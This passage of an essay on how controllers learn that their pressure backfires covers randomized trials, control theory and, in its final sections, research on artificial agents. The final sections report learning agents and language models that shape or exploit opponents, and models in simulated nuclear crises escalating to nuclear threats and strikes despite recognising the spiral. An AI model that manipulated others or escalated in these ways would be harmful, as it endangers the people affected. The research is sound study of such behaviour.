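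Another sign is a gain that fades after a regular delay. Resistance with a fixed response time would produce this pattern, but some gains wear off without any resistance. Staff may forget a training course within three months, for example. When a gain wears off, the result returns to where it would have been without the pressure, while backfire takes it lower. A result that keeps falling after the gain has gone is therefore a better sign of backfire, provided nothing else is pulling it down.

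Neutral people may also join the opposition, as villagers did when indiscriminate force left them no safer at home. But they might join because of a grievance unrelated to the agent's pressure. Suppose staff who never complained before join a union soon after their manager tightens supervision. If prices have risen faster than wages, they might have joined anyway. It would be more informative if most of the new members came from the most tightly supervised departments, but the manager may have targeted those departments because their staff were already unhappy.

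The last sign is resistance that continues when the agent changes method. A government that replaces fines with inspections, and then inspections with licences, may find that people evade each one. But a single obstacle can also defeat every method. A manager who tries deadlines, bonuses and extra staff may still deliver late each time because a supplier can't provide enough parts. If opponents counter each method in a way that would have been pointless against the previous one, they are probably responding to the agent. If every method fails at the same point, a single obstacle is more likely.

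One outside cause can produce all four signs, so seeing them together is weaker evidence of backfire than four independent signs would be. A deepening recession could make a government's task harder, wipe out its early gains, turn neutral people against it and spoil every policy it tries. Suppose the government considers backfire and recession equally likely, and each sign has an 80 percent chance of appearing under backfire and a 40 percent chance under recession. If the signs arose independently, seeing all four would raise the probability of backfire to 94 percent. If they always appeared together, seeing all four would raise it only to 67 percent, the same as seeing one.

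### Relaxing at random

To get better evidence, the agent needs its pressure to vary for reasons unrelated to the trouble it expects. Rowe suggested that someone who doesn't know which way a steering wheel works should borrow a car, find a wide open field and turn the wheel at random. Equitable Growth's *Evening Must-Read* reprints his advice and describes what prompted it. Sweden's central bank had raised interest rates because it feared financial instability. Inflation then fell, and the bank had to cut rates to below where they had started.

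The bank's motive makes this episode more informative than a rise in response to expected inflation, where the effect of the rise would be mixed with the effect of whatever worried the bank. But it is a single case with no comparison. Inflation was also falling in euro countries, so some of Sweden's fall might have happened anyway.

An agent that controls many places or people can get better evidence by easing the pressure on some of them, chosen at random, and leaving it unchanged on the rest. Random selection makes the two groups similar on average, including in ways nobody has measured, so outside events should affect both alike.

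In the worked example from the start, the agent wants y to be high and has held pressure at 20 and y at 20. It now halves the pressure in a randomly chosen half of its districts, just as a recession lowers y by 6 in every district.

| Periods since relaxing | y in relaxed districts | y in unchanged districts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 14.0 | −10.0 |
| 3 | 11.3 | 14.0 | −2.7 |
| 5 | 14.1 | 14.0 | +0.1 |
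| 10 | 17.4 | 14.0 | +3.4 |
| Long run | 19.0 | 14.0 | +5.0 |

An agent that relaxed everywhere would see y fall from 20 to 19 in the long run and wrongly conclude that relaxing had done harm. The comparison shows that relaxing left y 5 higher than it would otherwise have been, but an agent that ended the trial after three periods would still get the sign of the effect wrong.

The comparison also needs enough districts. Suppose y varies between districts by chance, with a standard deviation of 10. With 20 districts in each group, a measured difference of 5 would be compatible with a true effect from about −1 to 11. With 80 in each group, the range would narrow to about 2 to 8, which excludes zero.

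If the agent can't leave some districts unchanged permanently, it can relax them all in stages, choosing the order at random. Suppose it relaxes one batch immediately, another after ten periods and a third after twenty. If y dips and recovers on the same schedule after each batch starts, the relaxation is probably responsible. If y changes in all three batches on the same date, something else happened on that date. The agent should wait longer than the response time before relaxing the third batch, because after that no unchanged districts are left for comparison.

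Choosing districts at random doesn't prevent effects from spreading between groups. If opponents leave the relaxed districts to fight in the unchanged ones, the difference between the groups will exaggerate the benefit of relaxing. If people in the unchanged districts also grow calmer because they hear of the change, the difference will understate the benefit. The British badger trial chose its culling areas at random, and the dispute over it is still partly about disease in the surrounding land.

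People may also respond differently to a trial than to a lasting change. If they expect the pressure to return in six months, they have little reason to become less guarded, and the agent will underestimate what lasting restraint would achieve. Some agents also face only one party, so they can't randomly choose whom to stop pressuring. A government with one rival can at most randomize the dates of its concessions, and if the rival takes years to respond, a decade yields only a few comparisons.

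### Disturb it and see

A policy may fail because an opponent reacts to it or because a fixed obstacle blocks it. One way to distinguish these cases is the test for the controlled variable, from William Powers's perceptual control theory. The tester guesses which variable someone is controlling, predicts how far a disturbance would move it if nobody interfered, and then applies the disturbance. If the variable moves much less than predicted, the tester looks for whatever is cancelling the disturbance.

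The usual demonstration uses two identical rubber bands knotted together. *Do it yourself* (Runkel, 2003) describes one person pulling on one end while another holds the other end and keeps the knot over a dot. The knot rests halfway between their hands, so if the second hand stayed still, moving the first hand 10 centimetres to the right would move the knot 5 centimetres to the right. Instead, the second hand moves 10 centimetres to the left and the knot barely moves. Because the knot moves so much less than expected, we can infer that the second person is controlling its position.

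Watching someone act is a poor substitute for disturbing what they may be controlling. Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017), in *Control blindness*, showed people a 32-second video of this task and asked what one of the two had been told to do. None of the 102 people in their first study got it right, and many thought the person was drawing something. In an online study, 13 percent of those who hadn't seen the demonstration before gave the right answer. Telling people to watch the knot hardly helped. Of those 40 people, 5 were right, compared with 4 of the 39 told to watch the pen. So an agent may study its opponents' actions closely and still misjudge what they are protecting.

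The same test works on resistance. Suppose a factory produces about 100 crates a week however hard the manager pushes. She installs a faster machine that should raise output to 120, but output stays at 101 and the staff take longer breaks. The staff may be holding output near 100, or the lorry that collects the crates may have room for only about 100. She then swaps in a slower machine that should cut output to 80. If the staff skip their breaks and output stays at 99, they are controlling it, because a lack of room in the lorry couldn't keep output from falling.

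Disturbing the variable in both directions rules out a simple limit, but it doesn't rule out something like a nail, which holds a board in place against pushes from either side. Kennaway excludes nails because a control system draws on a source of energy to oppose the disturbance, so the tester has to find the opposing action as well as the steady result. If the disturbance is too strong or too fast for the system to counter, the variable will move and the test will miss real control.

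A positive result doesn't mean that the resistance is aimed at the agent. Kennaway describes a candle placed next to a room's thermostat, which senses the warmth and turns down the furnace, making the rest of the room colder. The thermostat responds only to its own temperature and would do the same for a crowd or a warm day, so anyone who looked inside it for a candle detector wouldn't find one. A manager who finds that staff are holding output at 100 should likewise ask what they would lose by producing more before deciding that they are against her.

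### Would it act differently if its actions had different results?

A thermostat always cancels a disturbance by the same rule, but a human opponent may switch to a new rule when the old one stops working. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different consequences. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water, but it is not an agent because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

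Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The ground is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose 75 percent of the time and on the other side 25 percent. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90 percent and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose the experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips 75 percent of the time. Choosing right then gives a 30 percent chance and choosing left gives 70 percent. A mouse that has learned about the change over repeated trials will switch to the left, but a clockwork mouse built to go right will keep going right.

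In a further experiment, the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. The mouse then stops adapting to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese.

The thermostat passes Powers's test because it holds the temperature steady against disturbances, but it fails the other test because it would still switch the heater on in a cold room if someone rewired the heater to cool. Kenton and colleagues would count the thermostat as an agent only together with its designers, who would have built it differently for a heater that cools. They say the same of most AI systems trained by trial and reward, where the training process adapts but the finished system usually does not.

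When a controller meets resistance from an opponent that follows a fixed rule, it can learn the rule once and plan around it. If the opponent adapts, a workaround may stop working once the opponent notices it, and results from experiments on its old behaviour will be wrong for its new behaviour.

The definition is harder to apply outside a laboratory. The experimenter has to change what an action leads to, and the system has to learn of the change, but nobody can easily change what rebellion achieves. The proof that the method works also assumes that every agent chooses the best available action, and people often don't.

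### When others know that the agent yields

If an agent has learned to relax when it meets resistance, others gain by resisting more than they otherwise would. The Uber drivers did something similar when they logged off together to stage a shortage so that the app would raise fares.

Suppose a government lifts an unpopular rule in any town that holds a large protest, and protesting puts a burden of 2 units on a town. Lifting the rule is worth 20 units to each of the 10 towns it seriously harms and 5 to each of the 90 towns it only annoys. All 100 will protest, and the government will conclude that the rule does serious harm everywhere. If the government raised the burden of protesting to 8 units, only the 10 seriously harmed towns would protest, but the whole burden would then fall on the towns with the best case.

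The method of Kenton and colleagues can miss this kind of resistance. They consider two agents whose choices each affect only the other's payoff. The first agent can still gain by behaving in a way that changes the second's policy, as a town does if it becomes known for protesting. Kenton and colleagues assume that agents don't use such indirect influence, so their method classes the first agent's behaviour as chance, like the weather. They leave open which agents learn to influence others in this way.

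The government could instead lift the rule in randomly chosen towns and announce that protests will not affect the choice. Annoyed towns would then have no reason to exaggerate. But harmed towns might also stop protesting, since it would gain them nothing. The government would therefore need another measure of harm, such as how many people move away.

Even when a lottery decides which towns get a rule, people may exaggerate their reactions if they know the results will be used to set later policy. Towns without the rule might behave unusually well, and towns with it unusually badly, to get the government to lift it everywhere. A single town among a hundred has little incentive to do this, because its behaviour hardly changes the average. The risk is greater if the towns coordinate, and greatest when there is only one opponent, because the result then depends entirely on that opponent's behaviour.

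## How a controller can learn that it is pushing the wrong way

An agent facing a single rival or machine has no untouched districts to compare against, so it can only vary its own pressure over time. Control engineers have studied an extreme version of this problem, in which the controller doesn't know whether its action raises or lowers the variable it controls.

The simplest case is

y′ = bu.

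Here y is the error, the distance from the target, and u is the controller's action. The constant b is unknown, and engineers call its sign the control direction. Setting u to −y shrinks the error if b is positive but makes it grow if b is negative. In 1983 the engineer Stephen Morse conjectured that no smooth rule could remove the error in every such system unless the sign was known. *Funnel control of nonlinear systems* (Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan, 2020) recounts how the mathematician Roger Nussbaum disproved this by constructing such a rule.

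### A gain that swings both ways

One version of Nussbaum's rule is

u = N(z)y

z′ = y²

N(z) = z² cos z.

The quantity z adds up the squared error over time, so it grows only while there is an error. N is the gain, the amount of action per unit of error. As z grows, the cosine repeatedly changes the sign of N, and the factor z² makes each swing larger. The controller pushes one way, then harder the other way, then even harder the first way, until a push removes the error.

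A little algebra shows why one of them must. The squared error changes at the rate 2yy′, which equals 2bN(z)y², or 2bN(z)z′. Each small increase in z therefore changes the squared error by 2bN(z) times that increase. If z starts at zero and the error at y₀, adding up these changes gives

y² = y₀² + 2b[(z² − 2) sin z + 2z cos z].

As z grows, the bracket swings between increasingly large positive and negative values. Whether b is positive or negative, the right-hand side eventually falls to zero, and so does the error.

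The table follows a run with b at −1 and an initial error of 1.

| Time | z | Gain | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 1.00 | +0.5 | 0.72 |
| 4.8 | 1.57 | 0 | 0.26 |
| 7.6 | 2.00 | −1.7 | 0.83 |
| 8.0 | 3.00 | −8.9 | 3.30 |
| 8.06 | 4.71 | 0 | 6.44 |
| 8.09 | 5.70 | +27 | 3.94 |
| 8.3 | 5.96 | +34 | 0.00 |

The controller happens to start in the right direction, and the error falls by three quarters. But z is still growing, so at time 4.8 the gain changes sign and the controller starts pushing the wrong way. The error grows to more than six times its original size before the gain's next, much stronger swing removes it.

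Small differences at the start can greatly change the run. If the initial error had been 0.9 instead of 1, the first swing would have been enough. If b had been +1, the controller would have started in the wrong direction, but the error would have peaked at only 1.4.

In some systems, the right direction to push depends on how hard the controller pushes. Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan (2025), in *Some Remarks on Positive/Negative Feedback*, construct a system in which the effect of an action reverses when its size passes about 22 and again at about 535. A controller with either sign can succeed because it can push harder until it reaches a range where its action has the effect it needs. They acknowledge that the example may seem artificial.

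### Swings, lags and hidden growth

Large swings are a common problem with Nussbaum's method. In *Extremum Seeking Nonovershooting Control of Strict-Feedback Systems Under Unknown Control Direction*, Lu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated a Nussbaum controller that started by pushing the wrong way, and it far overshot its target. Overshooting is unacceptable for a robot carrying a load beside a person, or for a pump filling a tank that must not overflow. A large swing would be worse for a government trying to learn whether threats calm or provoke a rival, because it might start a war.

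Disturbances can also keep the gain growing. In *Funnel control*, Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan (2023) give an example of a controller that knows the right direction and raises its gain while any error remains. Under a persistent disturbance, the error falls to 0.1 after 999 units of time, but the gain has reached 27 and will grow without limit. They solve this by having the controller stop raising its gain once the error is within a chosen tolerance. Nussbaum's method needs such a safeguard even more, because if z keeps growing, the gain will eventually push in the wrong direction again.

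A short lag can defeat the method altogether. Psillakis (2014), in *An extension of the Georgiou-Smith example*, describes a system that Tryphon Georgiou and Malcolm Smith analysed in 1997:

x′ = bu

y′ = M(x − y)

The true error is x, but the controller receives only y, which lags behind x. The larger M is, the shorter the lag. Georgiou and Smith showed that under Nussbaum's rule the error grows without limit whenever M is greater than 1.

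The lag slows the correction of an error more than it slows the error's growth. Suppose M is 4 and the gain is fixed so that bN has a magnitude of 24. The error then grows at a rate of 8 per unit of time if the direction is wrong, but shrinks at a rate of only 2 if it is right, and a higher gain would not make it shrink faster. Without the lag, both rates would be 24. The controller can therefore complete a swing in the right direction before the error has gone, then start a stronger swing in the wrong one. Psillakis analyses a remedy in which z also depends on the present error. This allows z to fall when the error shrinks quickly, so the gain is less likely to move too quickly past a setting that works.

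Delayed backfire breaks another of the method's assumptions, that the system's zero dynamics are stable. Zero dynamics are the changes inside a system while its output stays constant. In their 2020 paper, Berger and colleagues require these dynamics to be stable, which rules out right-half-plane zeros in a linear system.

The worked example at the start fails this requirement. In that example, y is the outcome itself, not an error, and holding it steady takes pressure that grows by about a tenth every period. Resistance grows with the pressure, but an observer who looked only at y would see perfect control.

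Nussbaum's method searches for the direction that removes the error now. In delayed backfire, the agent is already pushing in that direction, because more pressure immediately raises y. The method doesn't test for the lasting effect, which has the wrong sign.

### Adding a small oscillation

Extremum seeking can measure the lasting effect. The agent adds a small, regular oscillation to its pressure and checks whether the outcome rises and falls with it. The French engineer Maurice Leblanc described the idea in 1922 for a tram that would draw power from an overhead line without touching it. His design may never have been built, according to *Extremum seeking from 1922 to 2010*, a history of the method.

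Trollberg and Jacobsen (2018), in *Non-Uniqueness of Stationary Solutions in Extremum Seeking Control*, explain the usual procedure, which needs no model of the system. The controller adds a sine wave to its action and subtracts the average from the outcome, leaving only the fluctuations. It multiplies these by the same sine wave and averages the product. This average is positive if the outcome tends to be high when the action is high, and negative if it tends to be low. The controller then slowly shifts its average action in the direction that improves the outcome.

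Engineers use the method in two ways, one requiring a fast oscillation and the other a slow one. The fast oscillation replaces Nussbaum's gain in finding the immediate direction. Lu and colleagues can make the overshoot as small as they like, but only by raising the frequency and the strength of the controller. *Finite-Time stabilization of linear systems with unknown control direction via Extremum Seeking* (2021) also looks for a minimum frequency. The earlier difficulty remains in this use, since *Extremum Seeking Nonlinear Regulator with Concurrent Uncertainties in Exosystems and Control Directions* (Wang, Guay and colleagues, 2023) still assumes stable zero dynamics.

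To find the setting that works best in the long run, a controller must oscillate its action slowly. *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* (2021) distinguishes three time scales: the system's own response, the oscillation, and the slow adjustment of the average action. An agent worried about delayed backfire needs the slow oscillation, because a fast one would measure the immediate effect, which the agent already knows.

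### How long each oscillation must last

Suppose the agent in the worked example lets its pressure swing one unit above and below its average. Each full oscillation lasts T periods, and ω stands for 2π/T. Resistance still follows the earlier equation, r′ = a(ku − r), so it oscillates too, but late. One part of it rises and falls in step with pressure, and has the size

ka²/(a² + ω²).

The other part runs a quarter of an oscillation behind, and it cancels out when the agent multiplies by the sine wave and averages. Since the direct effect of a unit of pressure is 1, the agent measures

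1 − ka²/(a² + ω²).

For a very slow oscillation, ω is close to zero and the result is 1 − k, the true total effect. For a very fast one, the result is close to 1, the direct effect. When k is above 1, the result has the correct negative sign only if

T > 2π/(a√(k − 1)).

With a = 0.2 and k = 1.5, this limit is about 44 periods. The table uses the version with separate periods, in which resistance closes a fifth of its gap each period and the limit is about 43.

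| Length of each oscillation, in periods | Measured effect of one unit of pressure |
|---|---|
| 10 | +0.99 |
| 20 | +0.62 |
| 30 | +0.29 |
| 40 | +0.06 |
| 50 | −0.10 |
| 100 | −0.38 |
| 200 | −0.47 |
| No limit | −0.50 |

An agent whose oscillations last 20 periods would conclude that pressure helps. Repeating the test would make it more confident of the wrong answer.

A limit of 43 periods is surprisingly long, given that resistance moves halfway to its new level in about three periods and the benefit of a simple cut in pressure is visible by period 5. The oscillation takes longer because the pressure keeps changing, so resistance is always responding to earlier pressure. The averaging also gives the misleading start of each change as much weight as the end.

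The agent could save time by alternating between high and low pressure and using only the outcome from the last period at each level. Holding each level for nine periods is then just enough to get the right sign, though the measured effect is only −0.06. With 15 periods at each level, it is −0.37.

Weak backfire takes longer to detect. If each unit of pressure provoked 1.1 units of resistance instead of 1.5, a smooth oscillation would have to last about 95 periods for the controller to detect the backfire.

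Testing several kinds of pressure at once can take longer still. *On Delay-robustness of Extremum Seeking of Nonlinear Static Maps with Small Disturbance* (2026) analyses a controller that oscillates n inputs together and receives the outcome late. The controller can correct for any constant, known part of the delay by shifting the wave it compares with the outcome. For the part that varies unpredictably, the method needs a probing time scale more than 2ⁿ times the longest such delay, which means more than twice the delay for one input and more than 32 times for five.

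### Where a hurried probe comes to rest

If the relationship is linear, an agent that probes too fast keeps adding pressure without stopping. If it is curved, the agent may settle at a bad level of pressure and mistake it for the best. In the curved example from the mathematical section, resistance eventually reaches 0.025u². The best pressure is 20, which gives y = 40, compared with 30 at no pressure.

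| Length of each oscillation, in periods | Pressure where the agent settles | Long-run y |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22 | 39.9 |
| 50 | 27 | 38.6 |
| 30 | 42 | 27.8 |

The agent stops adjusting when the measured effect is zero. With oscillations of 30 periods, this happens at more than twice the best pressure, and the agent ends up worse off than if it had applied no pressure.

Chioua, Srinivasan and colleagues (2007), in *Effect of Excitation Frequency in Perturbation-Based Extremum Seeking Methods*, found the same kind of error in a simulated chemical reactor. The controller adjusted the flow through a tank to maximize the amount of a product that breaks down if it stays in the tank too long. The best flow was 24.016 per hour, but the controller settled at 24.019 with the slowest oscillation they tried and at about 14.6 with the fastest. They proved that the error grows roughly with the square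 of the frequency when the frequency is low, and that making the oscillation smaller doesn't remove it.

They also identified systems in which a small enough oscillation does remove the error. In those systems, the curve and the delay act one after the other, so at the best setting a small change in the action has no effect, however quickly it is made. In backfire, a small change at the best setting does have an effect at first, because the direct effect and the resistance act side by side and cancel only once the resistance has caught up.

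Slow probing doesn't always lead to the best setting either. Trollberg and Jacobsen simulated a tubular reactor in which the controller could come to rest at five settings. Three were stable, but only one was close to the best. The extra settings remained even when the probing was very slow, because the flow the controller adjusted also determined how fast the reactor responded. The controller was generally guaranteed to reach the best setting only if it started nearby.

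Something similar could happen with people. If heavy pressure drives opponents underground, they may organise more slowly, and a probe long enough under light pressure may be too short to detect their resistance. The agents that press hardest would then have the most trouble learning that they should stop.

### What a probe costs

Suppose the agent in the curved example holds pressure at 30. Its y settles at 37.5, and each extra unit of pressure provokes 1.5 units of resistance, as in the original example. y also varies randomly from period to period, with a standard deviation of 10. The agent varies its pressure by 5 in each direction for two oscillations of 100 periods each. It should measure an effect of about −0.38 with a standard error of 0.2, which is just about precise enough to be confident that the effect is negative.

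The swings in pressure cause only a small loss. High pressure lowers y slightly more than low pressure raises it, so y averages 0.31 lower than usual, a total of about 62 over the whole probe. Once the agent has learned that it was pushing the wrong way and has raised y to 40, it recovers that loss in 25 periods.

The agent loses much more by waiting. During the 200 periods of the probe, it forgoes the 2.5 units per period that the best pressure would have given it, or 500 in all. If a period is a month, the probe takes almost 17 years. Halving the swings would not help, because the agent would need four times as long to be equally confident. Larger swings would shorten the probe, but they are more dangerous if a brief extreme can do lasting damage.

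An impatient agent may draw the wrong conclusion from easing off. If the agent in the original example cuts its pressure from 20 to 10 but restores it after three periods, y jumps to 27.3, above its starting value of 20. Resistance faded while the pressure was lower, so the old pressure briefly works better than it did before. The agent will probably credit the higher pressure, although the gain came from easing off.

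### When a slow probe still fails

Some resistance persists after pressure falls, unlike in the examples so far. A family that has lost a son to shelling won't forgive the army when the shelling stops, and rivals may keep an alliance long after the threat that led to it has passed. In cancer treatment, breaks can restore a drug's effect only if drug-sensitive cells regain some of their share of the tumor during them.

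Suppose resistance in the worked example can rise but never fall, and the agent varies its pressure between 15 and 25. Each peak moves resistance closer to 37.5. Once resistance reaches that level, it stops changing, and the agent then measures an effect of +1. When the agent returns to its usual pressure of 20, y settles permanently at 12.5 instead of 20. An agent that doubts whether resistance can fade should therefore probe only by reducing pressure. If it cuts pressure to 10 and resistance stays at 30, y falls by 10 but returns to 20 when the agent restores the pressure.

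A probe also fails if others recognise it as temporary and wait for it to end. A regular oscillation is especially easy to predict. If resistance in the example stayed at 30, the agent would measure +1 however slow the oscillation was. Even partial recognition can give the measurement the wrong sign. If half of the resistance ignored the oscillation, an extremely slow probe would still measure +0.25, although a lasting increase in pressure would lower y by 0.5 per unit. The agent can make its probes harder to predict by varying their timing at random, but each probe must still last long enough for the resistance to respond.

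## Whether artificial agents anticipate resistance

An agent can predict the reaction to an action, notice the reaction, and change course because of it. It may do some of these and not others. For example, a driver may know that braking hard on ice causes a skid, feel the car begin to slide, and keep braking anyway. Researchers have examined these abilities in simple learning programs and in language models, mostly by having artificial agents play games against each other.

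### A learner that treats others as fixed

Many learning programs adjust their behaviour in whatever direction would increase their reward if everyone else carried on as before. They therefore account for the direct effect of pressure but not its total effect, which includes how others respond.

Suppose an agent sets the pressure u and its opponent sets the resistance r. Let V₁ be what the agent earns and V₂ what the opponent earns. At each step, a simple learner changes u by

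δ × ∂V₁/∂u

where δ sets the size of the agent's learning steps, and ∂V₁/∂u is how much V₁ would rise per extra unit of pressure if r stayed the same. In the worked example from the start, the agent earns y = 30 + u − r, so this is always 1. The learner keeps raising the pressure, however far y falls.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a rule, known as LOLA, that also allows for the opponent's next learning step. It changes u by

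δ × [∂V₁/∂u + η × ∂V₁/∂r × ∂²V₂/∂u∂r]

where η sets the size of the opponent's learning steps. The added term is the second-order correction. Its last factor is how much an extra unit of pressure increases the opponent's incentive to resist. Multiplying by η gives the extra resistance after one learning step, and ∂V₁/∂r is what each unit of that resistance does to the agent's earnings. Foerster and colleagues' agents had several settings each, but the rule has the same form.

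The opponent in the worked example behaves as if it were maximizing V₂ = −(r − 1.5u)²/2 with a learning rate η of 0.2. The correction is then 0.2 × (−1) × 1.5 = −0.3, so LOLA estimates the effect of pressure as 0.7, while the true long-run effect is −0.5. Because LOLA looks only one step ahead, it would still raise the pressure, though more slowly than without the correction. It would have to look five steps ahead to estimate a negative effect. If the opponent learned four times as fast, the correction would be −1.2 and LOLA would correctly reduce the pressure.

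### Learning to cooperate and to exploit

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players earn −1 each if both cooperate and −2 each if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 0 and the other earns −3. Defecting earns a player one point more in that round than cooperating, whatever the other player does.

Across 50 training runs, pairs of simple learners ended up defecting and earned an average of −1.98 per round, while pairs of LOLA learners earned −1.06. The LOLA learners had mostly learned tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. The correction term leads to this strategy because when an agent cooperates only with those who cooperate, its opponent earns more by cooperating and learns to do so.

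When a LOLA learner played a simple learner, LOLA scored −1.28 and the simple learner −1.54. Both did better than two simple learners playing each other, but LOLA gained more. The term that leads an opponent to cooperate can also lead it to accept a worse deal, and Foerster and colleagues described their method as a way to exploit a naive learner.

These results came from agents that could read their opponents' internal settings. In a more complex coin-collecting game, LOLA learners with this access took coins of their own colour, the cooperative choice, about 80 percent of the time. When they had to infer the settings from their opponents' behaviour, the figure fell to about 60 percent.

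LOLA also assumes that its opponent is a simple learner, so two LOLA learners model each other incorrectly. *COLA* (2022) calls their behaviour "arrogant", because each assumes that it can shape the other without adapting in return. It corrects this by making each agent's assumptions consistent with how the other really learns. Another successor, stable opponent shaping, blends LOLA with a more stable method, according to *LOQA* (2024).

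In 2022 Chris Lu and colleagues addressed LOLA's short horizon. Their agent learns by trial over many of its opponent's learning steps, so it can discover effects that take several steps to appear. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, adapted this approach to language models. They had two copies of Gemma 2, a small Google model, play five episodes of 20 rounds. One copy, the "shaper", learned only after all five episodes, from its total earnings, while its opponent learned after each episode.

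The table gives average earnings per round after training, over five training runs for each shaper.

| Game | Each of two simple learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a shaper that earns most from mutual cooperation | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the game of chicken, each player does best by going straight while the other swerves, but both suffer badly if neither swerves. In the stag hunt, both do best by hunting a stag together, but each can safely catch a hare alone. Most pairs of simple learners settled for hares, but every pair with a shaper learned to hunt the stag.

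The ordinary prisoner's dilemma is the most worrying case. The opponent could have earned at least 1 per round by always defecting, but it kept cooperating and earned only 0.10. The shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it further. An agent that anticipates resistance in this way may find how to avoid it without easing the pressure.

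The opponent was unusually easy to exploit, though, because it saw only the last round's moves. A person or a more capable model might have noticed the decline and quit. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested only one small model, which chose between two moves and could not negotiate. Their results show that language models can learn shaping, but not that they do it without being trained to.

### When a model expects the other side to yield

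Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, tested how 15 language models behave in such games without special training. One of the 15, GPT-5.1, wrote the 1,535 scenarios about high-stakes risks. In one, a defence minister decides whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival faces the same choice. Each model played both sides and made one decision for each, so the test measures how models anticipate others' choices but not how they respond to resistance.

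The models reached the best outcome for the two sides combined in 61 percent of cases on average. The figure was 47 percent in the prisoner's dilemma and 77 percent in chicken, where both sides fare very badly if neither yields. DeepSeek V3.2 went from 8 percent in the prisoner's dilemma to 87 percent in chicken, and Gemini 3 Flash from 18 to 91 percent. Many models therefore seem to hold back when the payoffs show that a clash would be terrible for them too.

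This restraint weakened when Cobben and colleagues gave six of the models versions of the scenarios in which the two sides could exchange messages or sign contracts. Both changes improved outcomes overall but worsened them in chicken. Models often went straight when told that the other side would swerve, and the share of chicken games that ended in a crash rose from 6 percent to 26 percent with messages and 38 percent with contracts.

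A driver who is sure that the other will swerve has good reason to go straight. But both drivers had been told that the other would swerve, and each treated the other's choice as fixed, much as a simple learner does. An agent that has good reason to expect no resistance may push harder and so provoke more resistance.

The messages and contracts were descriptions that the researchers added to the prompt, so some of the effect may come from how the descriptions were worded. Wording did affect results elsewhere. When Cobben and colleagues stated the payoffs as numbers alongside the story, the share of best outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken fell by about 11 percentage points across 14 models. So a model's restraint in one version of a dilemma is weak evidence of how it would act in another.

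### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states and respond to each other's moves. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

In each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the other's next action, announced what they intended to do, and then simultaneously chose one of 30 options. Payne scored each option, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The models did not see the scores.

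Nuclear threats and strikes seldom brought compliance. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of 268 nuclear-level actions, and after 18 percent of those that involved using tactical nuclear weapons or something more severe. Payne reports that opponents typically escalated in response, though he doesn't say how often they held their position. When opponents did de-escalate, they only used less force. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something.

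The game's rules encouraged this. In each turn, the side that acted more forcefully gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that backed down was therefore likely to lose territory immediately. Payne also doesn't report how often models de-escalated after milder actions, so we can't tell from the 25 percent whether nuclear threats made opponents more or less willing to yield.

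Pressure met resistance in this tournament, but the side that applied more of it often won, so a low rate of compliance does not mean that pressure backfired. In the nine games without a deadline, Claude escalated steadily and won all six that it played against other models. GPT-5.2 was restrained in those games and lost all four that it played against other models. Its opponents learned that it would not retaliate and pressed harder.

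The simulation leaves out much of what makes control backfire between states. A real state that behaved like Claude might have faced an alliance, but the game had only two players, so none could form. The game also ended before the winner had to govern what it had taken or face a rearmed opponent.

How far a crisis escalated depended on which models were playing. In a scenario about defending an ally, Claude and Gemini escalated to threatening strategic nuclear strikes within 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, such as alerts. As in Richardson's equations, escalation can stay limited when both sides react weakly to each other, but it runs away when both react strongly.

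### Seeing the spiral and carrying on

Payne's models often predicted their opponents fairly well. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts missed by an average of 85 points on the scale that ends at 1,000. Overall, GPT-5.2 predicted more restraint than its opponents showed. When the models underestimated an opponent, they usually did so by a wide margin, with average errors between 135 and 179 points.

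Some of these errors came after a model had identified the danger. In one game with a 12-turn limit, Claude was close to victory on turn 11. It noted that GPT-5.2 seemed reluctant to use nuclear weapons but that "desperation may override those constraints", then forecast a nuclear demonstration, which scores 250. GPT-5.2 instead threatened a strategic nuclear strike, which scores 850, and won the game.

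Noticing a spiral didn't reliably lead to restraint either. In a game against Gemini, Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for an attack, and it de-escalated. In a game against a copy of itself, it described an extremely dangerous spiral and then launched a broad nuclear campaign. Although it had understood the spiral model of conflict, it acted on the deterrence model, reasoning that if it backed down, every rival would learn that pressure worked.

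GPT-5.2 had the opposite problem. In games without a deadline, it recognised that opponents were taking its restraint for weakness, but it stayed restrained and kept losing. In one self-assessment, it wrote that its awareness was "not yet translating into strong corrective mechanisms". An agent may therefore fail to change course whether it is applying too much pressure or too little.

When games had deadlines, GPT-5.2's median peak score rose from 175 to 900, and it won six of its eight games against other models. An agent that expects the game to end next turn has no reason to worry about later resistance. However, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the change.

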